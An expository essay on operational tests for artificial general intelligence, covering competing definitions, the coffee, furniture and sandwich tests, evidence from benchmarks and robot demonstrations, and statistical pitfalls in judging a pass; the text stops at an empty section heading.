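# Operational Tests for Artificial General Intelligence: Household Tasks, Professional Exams and Multimodal Tests

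## What it means to test for artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. It contrasts with narrow systems, such as a program that can only play chess. Definitions differ on which people the system must match, on which tasks, and whether physical work counts. Researchers also disagree on whether any existing system qualifies.

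Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 while writing about automated military production, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel revived it around 2002. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the term's appeal as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Some researchers felt that colleagues who trained computers for single tasks had lost sight of the goal of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone with narrower aims.

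The term has since come into use outside the research literature. OpenAI suggested that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the release of its Astra model on September 3, 2026. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others AI systems still lack essential abilities. Part of the confusion comes from mixing up generality, the range of things a system can do, with level, how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word) were general but barely articulate.

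### From a concept to a test

A ruler measures length directly, but AI tests measure abstract qualities indirectly because no definite metric for those qualities exists, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) of Google DeepMind likewise argue that it is hard to know how close AGI is because the empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence are lacking.

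Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so it is usually assessed with an operational test, which uses a stated task, a set of conditions and a pass mark as a proxy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Alan Turing considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, and in 1950 he replaced it with a more precise question about a conversation game. The coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's home, is another operational test.

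One idea of AGI is that it should cope with everyday life as a person does. To test this, a tester might require a robot to make a sandwich in a kitchen it has never entered, within half an hour and with no human controlling it. The pass mark might be an edible sandwich in nine kitchens out of ten. These choices let anyone watching judge whether the robot passed, but they make it less certain that passing has much to do with coping with everyday life.

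### Three definitions and one imagined system

A test for artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a definition of it, and three definitions are in wide use. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes AGI as "matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *ARC-AGI Series*, the home page for a set of puzzle tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize, defines it as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

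A hypothetical AI system has no body and has been trained on millions of worked examples from every academic subject and every desk job. It scores as well as a well-educated adult on a broad battery of mental tests, and firms let it handle their accounts, translations and contracts unsupervised. But when it learns a card game with newly invented rules, it needs ten thousand hands to play as well as a person does after ten.

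This system passes under the first definition, at least if the battery contains little learning on the spot. Whether it passes under the charter is unclear. It outperforms people at desk work but cannot nurse, cook or lay bricks, and whether desk work makes up "most" economically valuable work depends on whether one counts wages, hours or occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies this gap in the charter's wording and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences of definition. The system fails under ARC Prize's definition by a factor of a thousand. If it is attached to a capable robot, it may well pass under the charter, but the other two results will not change.

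Each definition has critics. ARC Prize considers the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, since developers can obtain skill at particular tasks by supplying enough training data. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) adds that a machine may displace a worker simply because it is cheap. The paper also acknowledges that effects on work are a large part of why people care about AGI, and it reports a concern that ARC Prize's puzzles, being of one kind, may measure only an aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

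Aguilera Briones also tested the competing definitions on a real argument, which holds that AI systems already count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support this claim under a definition that counts performance on chosen tasks, but not under definitions that require a full profile of abilities or efficient learning. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be settled without evidence that machines were broadly replacing workers. Although the 2024 and 2025 evidence is now old, the phrase "well-educated adult" is still ambiguous. It fits both the task-based definition, which requires a machine to beat this adult at selected tasks, and the full-profile definition, which requires it to match the adult at everything on the list.

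### Two errors, and what a pass can prove

A test can pass a system that is not general, or fail one that is. Chess is the standard example of a false pass. In the 1970s many people thought chess required all of rational thought, which implied that a machine champion would be able to think. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it was good only at chess. Tests that require hands, such as the coffee test, can make the opposite error. They would have failed the physicist Stephen Hawking, who, as Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

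What a pass or a failure shows depends on whether the tester treats the task as a necessary or a sufficient condition for AGI. If every AGI must be able to do the task, a failure rules a system out, but a pass is only weak evidence that the system is an AGI. If the task is a sufficient condition, any system that passes is an AGI, and one that fails may still be one. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that Turing treated success in the conversation game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so it was not a definition of thinking.

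The claim that passing a behavioural test is sufficient for intelligence is very strong. The philosopher Ned Block attacked it with an imaginary creature, Blockhead, which looks up every response in a vast table written in advance. Blockhead behaves exactly like a person but, in Block's view, is no more intelligent than a toaster. Nobody could build it, since a table covering just fifty conversational exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, according to a calculation cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The example still shows that behaviour alone does not logically guarantee intelligence, unless one is willing to call the table intelligent, as a few philosophers are.

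Most tests are better understood as evidence. How much a pass should move anyone depends on how often systems that are not general would pass too:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a general system passes ÷ chance that a non-general system passes)

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a system is general when fewer non-general systems would pass it. Suppose 90% of general systems would pass a certain test, and 30% of non-general ones. A pass then triples the odds that a system is general, so a tester who thought this 10% likely should now think it 25% likely. If the questions had leaked and 80% of non-general systems would pass, the same result should raise the tester's estimate from 10% to only about 11%. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes roughly this view of performance tests as a class, calling them probably necessary but insufficient as evidence for AGI.

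### Five terms for judging a test

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. A spelling test, for example, would have very little construct validity as a test of literary talent. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the evidence a tester can look for: whether the test covers the whole quality or only the part that is easy to measure, whether scores track some outside sign of the quality, and whether they correlate with tests of related qualities but not with tests of unrelated ones. AGI tests are especially vulnerable to poor coverage. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, observes that researchers want agents that can do any human job but evaluate them on narrow individual tasks.

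Developers of benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with known answers) often test for a quality without an agreed definition of it. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which used a contested definition or none at all.

Validity also depends on how a score is interpreted. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates this with legal tests. A high score may fit "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about a supplied text" and "recognizing patterns in familiar questions" equally well, but these interpretations predict different performance when a client needs a memo that relies on current law. Reynolds also gives an example of a claim that went beyond its evidence. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination (invented content) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation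 measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

A test is saturated when systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines saturation by the spread of scores among models released around the same time. As the standard deviation approaches zero, the test stops providing information. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best scores up to 2025 follow a curve that flattens at about 94%, so two models that score 93% might differ considerably in ability without the test showing it.

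Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, gives the example of a Claude model playing Pokémon in a talk on AI Engineer's site. The model's training data already included material about the game, so observers could not tell from its play whether it was learning or recalling. Hawkins proposes a remedy from data science, which is to train a system only on material from before a certain date and test it on work that people produced afterwards. For instance, one could give a system the literature that preceded the Bitcoin white paper and see whether it produces something equivalent. This is expensive because it requires controlling all of the system's training data.

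The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test and sets its tools, its memory and the information it receives between steps. A model that often gets ten-digit multiplication wrong can get it right once its harness includes a calculator. Whoever reports the result then has to say whether the model passed alone or together with its harness.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test that the AI system takes. For the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) gave the tasks to hundreds of participants and required that at least two people had solved each task in two attempts or fewer. This does not mean that any single participant solved every task, or that a typical person would score 100%.

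### The step from people to machines

Most of these tests apply to machines an inference that people make about one another every day. A person who can do a particular task can usually do many others, and an employer who hires someone because of their law degree is usually right to rely on this. Applied to a machine, the inference is that if it can do the task, it can do many others too.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer cites the usual finding that a single common factor accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Psychologists disagree about what the factor is and whether it reflects anything beyond schooling and culture, but the correlation is well established.

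*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task is evidence of general ability in people but not in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through a broader capacity that will also serve for other tasks. A program's makers can instead write their own understanding of the task into it, or give it so much practice that it rarely meets an unfamiliar situation. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

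Language models are less narrow than the game-playing programs that came before them. Krakauer treated models as if they were people sitting a battery of tests, and found that one common factor explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models. This is a tighter link than in humans, but the models form a series in which each improves on the last, and they learn from overlapping data. Later models do better than early ones on every benchmark, which produces a strong correlation whatever the cause. In a four-benchmark version, the figure fell from 92% to 64% once models trained for step-by-step reasoning appeared, though that group contains only four models. The correlation also covers only written tests, so it doesn't show whether models that do well on them can do household tasks.

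Defenders of the inference reasonably reply that nobody examines a person's brain to check for understanding either. Chen and colleagues accept that no single test is definitive, but argue that evidence from behaviour accumulates for machines as it does for people, and conclude that AGI already exists. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin answers that knowing where behaviour came from is part of the evidence. A shopper can normally identify fruit at a glance, but not after learning that someone has been stocking the shelves with convincing imitations.

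Maudlin seems right that origins matter, though more for some tasks than others. The inference from success at a task to general intelligence is weakest where a shortcut exists, as in chess, and stronger where the task draws on many abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that language is such a task, because mastering it opens up an unlimited range of other requests. Chollet also allows one exception, for a test of learning new skills across a broad range.

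The shortcuts are hard to foresee because different tasks are difficult for machines than for people. Moravec's paradox, from 1988, is the observation that what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, and the reverse. Computers did advanced mathematics while robots struggled to fold laundry or turn a doorknob. A person who passes a bar exam can almost certainly clear a table, but a machine that passes one may not be able to. Mitchell tells Scientific American that when handling objects stayed difficult for machines, AGI was redefined as mastery of cognitive tasks, and later as whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. ARC Prize uses the same asymmetry, choosing puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines.

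### What the tester has to decide

A tester has to define artificial general intelligence first, because every later choice depends on the definition. "Human-level" is not specific enough. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people vary too much in schooling, culture and access to tools to provide a fixed reference point. The tester therefore has to name a comparison group, since the median adult, the well-educated adult and the expert set three different thresholds.

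The tester should then choose tasks that follow from the definition, and settle on them before seeing what the candidate systems are good at. Otherwise, someone making a claim of AGI could pick tasks that make almost any capable system look general. It also helps to ask how a system with no general ability might pass each task.

The test conditions cover the harness, the time limit, the number of attempts, how much a human may help and what the system may have seen in training. People in the comparison group need matching conditions. ARC-AGI-2, for example, gives both people and AI systems two attempts.

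The tester can then set a pass mark. Raising it reduces the number of non-general systems that pass but increases the number of general systems that fail. The tester should also decide at this stage how many trials to run, because one success in one kitchen may be luck.

The last element of a test is the judge. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could apply that test, and both companies would have a financial stake in the result. Aguilera Briones wants such interests recorded, along with who may certify a pass, who may change the rule and whether anyone can appeal, but does not regard them as proof that a verdict is wrong.

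## Setting a household task: coffee, furniture and sandwiches

Choosing a chore for a household test is easier than setting the conditions, and the early proposals had few conditions. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell jokes and get into fights, according to Scientific American. The list covers many human activities but includes no pass mark for any of them.

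Around 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test, which Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025) describe in *React to This (RTT)* as an expansion of Turing's original idea. A judge should be unable to tell the candidate from a person by how it sees, moves and handles objects, as well as by how it talks. This is a very high bar, and part of it is imitating people. Later household tests mostly still required physical action but no longer required the candidate to imitate a person.

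### The coffee test

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, usually gets the credit for the coffee test, but he first predicted that no machine would ever do it. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces the remark to a PC World interview of July 2007. A blog post from the same month, Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), quotes his argument that nobody could just program a robot to make coffee, because a person spends ten or twenty years learning what the job takes, such as finding the kitchen in a strange house and recognizing the coffee machine. The blogger replied that Deep Blue never learned chess either, because its programmers did the learning for it. By 2015, Wozniak was challenging inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup, as Weber reports in *What Does 'The Woz' Want?* (2015).

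The remark became a test in October 2009, at a University of Tennessee workshop on measuring progress toward AGI. A participant set out the rules in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) published them with small changes. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home. It has to knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen, find the coffee and equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

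These rules specify how the test starts and ends, how the householder is chosen and what help is allowed. They don't specify a time limit, the number of homes or what happens if the robot breaks a cup. A shorter version, which MIRI quotes from Goertzel and colleagues, also leaves out the householder and only requires the robot to enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee.

The designers argued on economic grounds that success would indicate generality. Programmers could store a description of every coffee machine on sale, but not the movements for every combination of machine, cupboard, worktop and coffee tin. It would be cheaper to build a robot that can learn chores, and such a robot could learn other chores too. Descartes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reasoned similarly. He thought a machine needed a separate arrangement of parts for each kind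 of action, so it could never have enough to handle every situation in life.

The 2009 account mentions an even cheaper solution, which is to build a coffeemaker into the robot. Its author took this to show that nobody would bother to hand-code the skills for coffee alone. The 2012 rules narrow this loophole by adding the word "local" to the supplies and equipment the robot must locate. Other shortcuts are harder to foresee. MIRI's example is the self-driving car, which an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken as proof of AGI. Google developed its self-driving car partly by mapping almost every road in the country in advance. The equivalent in a coffee test would be scanning the kitchens beforehand.

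### Students, furniture and cooks

Ben Goertzel's robot college student test, from 2012, sets a much longer task. A robot enrols at a university, takes classes in the same way as human students and earns a degree. MIRI ranked this above the coffee test in apparent difficulty, but that order now looks doubtful, since software can do much of the written work of a degree without being able to navigate a campus. The difficulty depends on what "in the same way" covers, because the robot would need good hands for chemistry practicals but no body for reading, writing and discussion.

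Adams and colleagues deliberately designed a high-school scenario that does not require a robot body. The system appears as an avatar on a classroom screen, and monitoring equipment or hidden staff convert speech and gestures into symbols for it. Testers can therefore study learning and social understanding without waiting for advances in robotics.

The flat-pack furniture test came out of a January 2015 workshop in Austin, Texas, on replacing the Turing test with a set of events. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who co-chaired the workshop, described an "Ikea test" in Vice's *The Plan to Replace the Turing Test with a Turing Olympics*. The machine would have to see the parts, interpret the instructions and assemble the furniture, probably in simulation at first and eventually with real objects. Accounts differ on the details. In the BBC's *Is flat-pack furniture the ultimate test for robots?*,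 a machine works from a diagram. In Nautilus, a robot holds a piece in place while a human teammate turns the screw, which depends far more on following what another person is trying to do.

Charles Ortiz of the speech-recognition company Nuance developed the idea into a physically embodied Turing test. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) summarize it in *Beyond the Turing Test* as covering language, perception, reasoning and action. John Pavlus describes the test in a guide printed with Marcus's *Am I Human?* (2017). In the construction track, a robot builds a structure from a pile of parts, using spoken, written and illustrated instructions. In the exploration track, it gets toy blocks and a series of open-ended requests, such as to build a wall, then a house, then a garage attached to the house. At the end of each track, the robot explains what it did.

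Ortiz thought the test was almost impossible to game unless someone put instructions for building everything on the internet. Language models have since learned many instructions from the internet, which somewhat weakens the construction track. The exploration track is less affected because a judge can invent requests on the day. But the test is slow, tedious and hard to automate.

Marcus returned to kitchen tasks in 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered Musk a bet. One of its terms, as The Next Web (2022) quotes them, was that AI in 2029 would not be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) repeated the criterion in Fortune, with a reference to Wozniak. "Arbitrary" is a usable condition because it stops developers from choosing the kitchen, but "competent"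 is too vague, since it could describe a parent who makes dinner or a cook who makes sixty lunches an hour.

None of these proposals has become a standard. In September 2026, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* listed the coffee and robot student tests and stated that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

### What a sandwich test has to fix

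Making a sandwich is in one respect a better test than making coffee. In many homes, making coffee now takes only the press of a button, while making a sandwich still requires handling soft bread, a knife and a filling that slides about.

The kitchen should belong to someone unconnected with the developers, and a third party should draw it at random from a pool of volunteers' homes. The test rules should define "never seen" as no visit, no floor plan, no photographs and no training data recorded in that home. The developers should learn the address only on the day of the test.

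Suppose the kitchen holds bread, butter, cheese, tomatoes and a knife, all where the householder normally keeps them. The robot brings no food or equipment of its own. Ready-sliced cheese and a tub of softened butter make the task easier, because each removes one of the harder steps.

The request "Make a cheese and tomato sandwich" specifies the food, while "Could you make me some lunch?" leaves the robot to find out what the person wants. Developers who know the exact sentence in advance can train on it, so the householder should word the request unless the test is only about handling food.

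Adams and colleagues guessed that a ten-year-old who had spent a week practising in various homes could make coffee in the vast majority of others. A robot may have had thousands of hours of demonstrations. This difference doesn't matter if the definition of AGI counts only performance, but it may decide the result if the definition counts learning efficiency. Developers should disclose the amount of practice in either case.

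The coffee rules sensibly let the robot ask questions, since a human guest would ask some too. But if it asks which cupboard, shelf and jar to use and which way the lid turns, the householder is doing most of the thinking. The tester can limit the number of questions and rule out any about how to perform a step. The rules should also ban teleoperation (remote control by a person) and any outside advice.

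**Time.** The half-hour limit is a guess. It would be better to time several people who are new to the kitchen as they make the same sandwich, then allow the robot perhaps three times their median time.

For the sandwich task, the tester could require two pieces of bread with the requested filling between them, in a state that the householder is willing to eat. Someone will still have to decide whether to accept an open sandwich, a slice that fell on the floor or a shop-bought sandwich that the robot found in the fridge. The shop-bought sandwich would satisfy a hungry householder but show almost nothing about how well the robot can use its hands.

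For safety, a person stands by with a stop button. Every press counts as a failure, because otherwise the developers could use the button to rescue the robot from its mistakes. Injury, fire and serious damage also end the trial.

The number of kitchens matters as much as the pass mark. With ten kitchens and a pass mark of nine, a robot that succeeds 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. With thirty kitchens and a pass mark of 27, that chance falls to about 1%, while a robot that succeeds 95% of the time still has about a 94% chance of passing. These figures assume the kitchens are independent, so thirty flats with the same fittings in one new building would not be a suitable sample.

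### Three versions of the test

| | Rehearsed bench | New kitchen | New kitchen, vague request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Developers' own bench | Volunteer's home, drawn at random | Volunteer's home, drawn at random |
| Ingredients | Known, in fixed positions | Known, in their usual places | One expected item missing |
| Request | Fixed sentence | Named sandwich | "Could you make me a sandwich? Nothing heavy." |
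| Ability added | Handling food and tools | Searching, recognizing, adapting | Interpreting, substituting, asking |

At a workbench where it has rehearsed, a robot can succeed by repeating one sequence of movements with small corrections. According to reports from around 2011, research robots at the Technical University of Munich made a sandwich. Adams and colleagues wrote in 2012 that robots still could not make coffee in a stranger's house because of limits in vision, manipulation, language and planning. Both claims can be true, because the sandwich could have been made in a prepared room, with a known loaf and after many rehearsals. By the formula for updating on a pass, such a result should barely change the estimated probability that the robot has general intelligence, since a program written for one sandwich would also pass.

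The furniture test has the same problem. An IEEE Spectrum article, reposted in *Autonomous Robots 'May' Have Mastered The Assembly Of IKEA Furniture* (2018), described robots that slowly and carefully assembled an Ikea chair. Whether that passes Marcus's test depends on whether the robots or their programmers interpreted the instructions.

A fixed sequence of movements won't work in a new kitchen. The robot has to search for the bread, recognize a brand of butter it hasn't seen before, and open a drawer that sticks. It also has to notice when something goes wrong, such as a tomato rolling off the board, and carry on. Because the ingredients and the request are simple, a failure probably comes from perception, movement or recovery rather than from misunderstanding the householder.

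The vague request also tests the robot's judgement about what someone wants. Most people would use rolls if there were no sliced bread, but they might ask if there were no cheese. The missing item should vary between homes so that developers cannot prepare for it. In a few homes, the right outcome should be no sandwich, for instance because the only bread is mouldy. A robot trained always to finish the job would fail there. Judges will disagree about which substitutions are reasonable, so the tester should present the same situations to a group of people beforehand and accept whatever a good share of them would do.

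### Whether general intelligence needs a body

A system that fails in every new kitchen is not an AGI under a definition that includes physical work. Other definitions mention only cognitive tasks, and people disagree about whether a kitchen test includes any.

Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* argues for household tests because human-level AI should be able to do the jobs humans do. Housekeeping is one of those jobs, and it includes making coffee, among other tasks. I think the better argument is about where the difficulty lies.

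Noticing that the jar is empty, guessing which cupboard holds the bread and changing plans when the knife is too blunt are all cognitive tasks. As Adams and colleagues put it, the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them", whereas in a written exam the problems are already stated.

Some people go further and hold that intelligence requires a body. A reader of Marcus's newsletter argues that words stand for things and actions that only a body can experience. This view is hard to reconcile with how much models trained largely on text can now do, and the case for a kitchen test doesn't depend on it.

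The most common objection is that a robot may fail because of poor hands and sensors. Another reader of the newsletter pointed out that AGI could exist by 2029 and still fail the cook test because nobody had built a dexterous enough robot. In a later bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus left out physical tasks such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

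A tester can check whether the robot's hands caused a failure by having a person operate the same robot remotely, through the same cameras and in the same kitchens. If the person makes the sandwich in nine homes out of ten and the software makes it in two, the hardware was good enough and the fault lies in the software. If the person also fails, the tester learns little about the software's intelligence.

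Simulation is another way to rule out hardware as a cause of failure. In *BuilderBench* (2025), agents control a simulated robot, explore without supervision and then have to build block structures they have not seen before, drawn from a set of more than 40. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents based on GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash failed the hard tasks, usually because they did not learn the key skills. Newer models have replaced both, so the result illustrates the method better than it shows current ability. Ortiz also had reservations about virtual tests, because real objects slip and real rooms have draughts.

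A second objection is that people who cannot use their hands, such as Stephen Hawking, would fail every version of the sandwich test. Defenders of physical tests can answer that Hawking could have directed someone else to make the sandwich, and a tester can let a machine do the same. A volunteer wears a camera and an earpiece and follows the system's instructions without contributing ideas. The system must still search, plan and recover from mistakes, but most of the need for dexterity is gone, though the volunteer will still adjust their grip without being told. A system that fails under these conditions has a problem other than poor dexterity.

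The last objection is that automation rarely copies the way people work. A dishwasher does not wash plates at a sink as a person would, and a robot vacuum cleaner is far easier to build than a robot that pushes an ordinary one. An intelligent system might provide lunch by redesigning the kitchen or ordering a delivery, so its failure to imitate a cook would show little about its ability to reach goals. The reply is that people also cope in places that nobody has adapted for them, and an unfamiliar kitchen tests that ability. If engineers rebuild the kitchen to suit the machine, they have done part of the task themselves. If the system plans and arranges the changes on its own, most of the credit belongs to the system, but the tester then needs a different test that specifies the lunch and leaves the method open.

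## How robots do on household tasks, and what a demonstration proves

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson filmed himself doing 15 chores and offered medals to the first robots that could do them. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* has five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work), each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. To win silver for tools, a robot has to make a peanut butter sandwich, starting and ending with the jar closed, and cut the sandwich in half. The gold tasks include using a key, peeling an orange by hand and hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out.

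To win, a team must submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task without human control in at most ten times Holson's time. These rules are stricter than the ones most robot companies set themselves. But unlike the sandwich test described earlier, they let the team choose the kitchen and require only one success.

Holson picked tasks that seemed just out of reach of the usual training method. In that method, a person teleoperates the robot through a short activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. Folding towels suits this method because the robot only has to pinch and pull, can see how the fold is going, and can be off by a centimetre or more. Spreading peanut butter takes a firm grip on a knife and, Holson assumed, a sense of force.

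### Eleven tasks in three months

Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. By December 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. That count seems slightly generous. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes 11 tasks from the list, but the company does not count one of them, peeling an orange, because the robot used a metal tool and the rules forbid tools. In the key task, the robot picked the key up from a table, whereas the rules have someone drop a keyring into its hand. A strict count is nine, including the sandwich.

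The company started with π0.6, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Staff then fine-tuned the model by training it further on recordings of each task. Most tasks took under nine hours of recordings, and turning a sock inside out took about eight. The robots had no force sensors. Holson, who visited the company, told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist lets the model estimate force by sight, for example from how far the knife squashes the bread.

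On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of a task. When staff fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training, it never succeeded and completed only 9%. This comparison is the best evidence of generality in the results because it suggests that earlier training on other tasks helped, but the robots still needed new recordings for each chore.

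Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He doesn't expect them sooner because making them reliable takes so long. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. He also warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times more data.

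Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II* sets 15 harder tasks, such as separating an egg, sorting a hand of cards and getting a duvet into its cover within 46 minutes. Some commenters had complained that robots in the first round waved a sponge without cleaning much, so one new task is to wipe up a ketchup spill without leaving residue. Holson also dropped the rule against speeding up videos, joking that robot companies would never follow it. Robots also kept completing tasks from the first list. In April 2026, gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* reported that a Chinese company's robot had peeled the orange by hand, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot did with a tool.

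### What a run of successes proves

A medal in Holson's contest takes one success. To see how little that says about reliability, suppose a robot has the same chance *p* of succeeding at every attempt. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then *p* to the power *n*. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which a run this good would happen only 5% of the time:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

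After one success, the 95% lower confidence bound on a robot's success rate is 5%, so the success could have come from a robot that fails 19 times out of 20. After ten successes with no failures, the bound is 74%. It takes 59 successes with no failures to raise the bound to 95%.

| Success rate to establish | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
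| 99% | 299 |

One failure raises the number of trials needed for 95% from 59 to 93. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because a developer who can keep adding trials will eventually get a good run.

The formula treats the task as a single event, but making a sandwich takes perhaps a dozen steps, from finding the bread to closing the jar. If the robot succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 78% of the time (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78). To finish nine sandwiches in ten, it needs a success rate of about 99.1% on every step. If the robot corrects half of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises from 98% to 99% per step, and from about 78% to 89% for the whole task.

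One mistake can also make further mistakes more likely. Physical Intelligence explains that a robot trained by imitation makes small mistakes, such as missing a grasp, and each one leaves it in a situation slightly different from those it learned from. The calculation above assumes that the steps are independent, so it may overestimate such a robot's chance of success.

Repeated trials in one kitchen mostly measure how a robot does in that kitchen, so the number of kitchens matters as well as the number of trials. A robot might always succeed in 60% of kitchens and always fail in the rest, perhaps because it can't open a certain kind of drawer. If a tester picks one kitchen at random and runs ten trials there, the robot has a 60% chance of a perfect score, and the formula then gives a lower bound of 74%, which is above its true success rate of 60% across all kitchens. With one trial in each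 of ten randomly chosen kitchens, its chance of a perfect score is only 0.6%.

### Faults to look for in a video

All these calculations assume that the viewer knows about every attempt. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, complained in IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) that for most robot videos, nobody outside the company knows how many attempts came before the one shown. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts. If the company shows only the best attempt, even the 5% lower bound no longer holds.

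Selection can also happen before filming. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* describes an air fryer experiment in which the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour rewording the instructions. Better wording is a real improvement, but a householder would not know which wording works, so a tester should finalize the instructions before the first trial.

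A video may not show that a robot is teleoperated. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) describes Tau Robotics, a firm that sends humanoid robots to clean homes while people pilot them from elsewhere. Tau is open about this, but a silent clip of its robot making a bed would look much like one of an autonomous robot. Viewers need a statement of who could control the robot and how often they did.

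Companies often speed up their videos of robots tidying, by as much as ten times, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. A cut can also hide the moment when someone picks up a dropped plate. Rivière and Denain cite a better example, an uncut hour of video in which a humanoid from the company Figure sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed.

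Task-specific training is the hardest fault to see, because the robot is working alone. Rivière and Denain noticed that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. A robot that learns from his recordings may pour very well and still fail the coffee test.

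Finally, people may have done part of the task before the camera started. In demonstrations of Zippy, a cooking robot, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. A robot at Berkeley positioned planks for an Ikea shelf, but a person drove in all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to hold. Based on this evidence, Rivière and Denain put furniture assembly in the lowest of their five categories, "early research stage".

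### Robots in homes they have never seen

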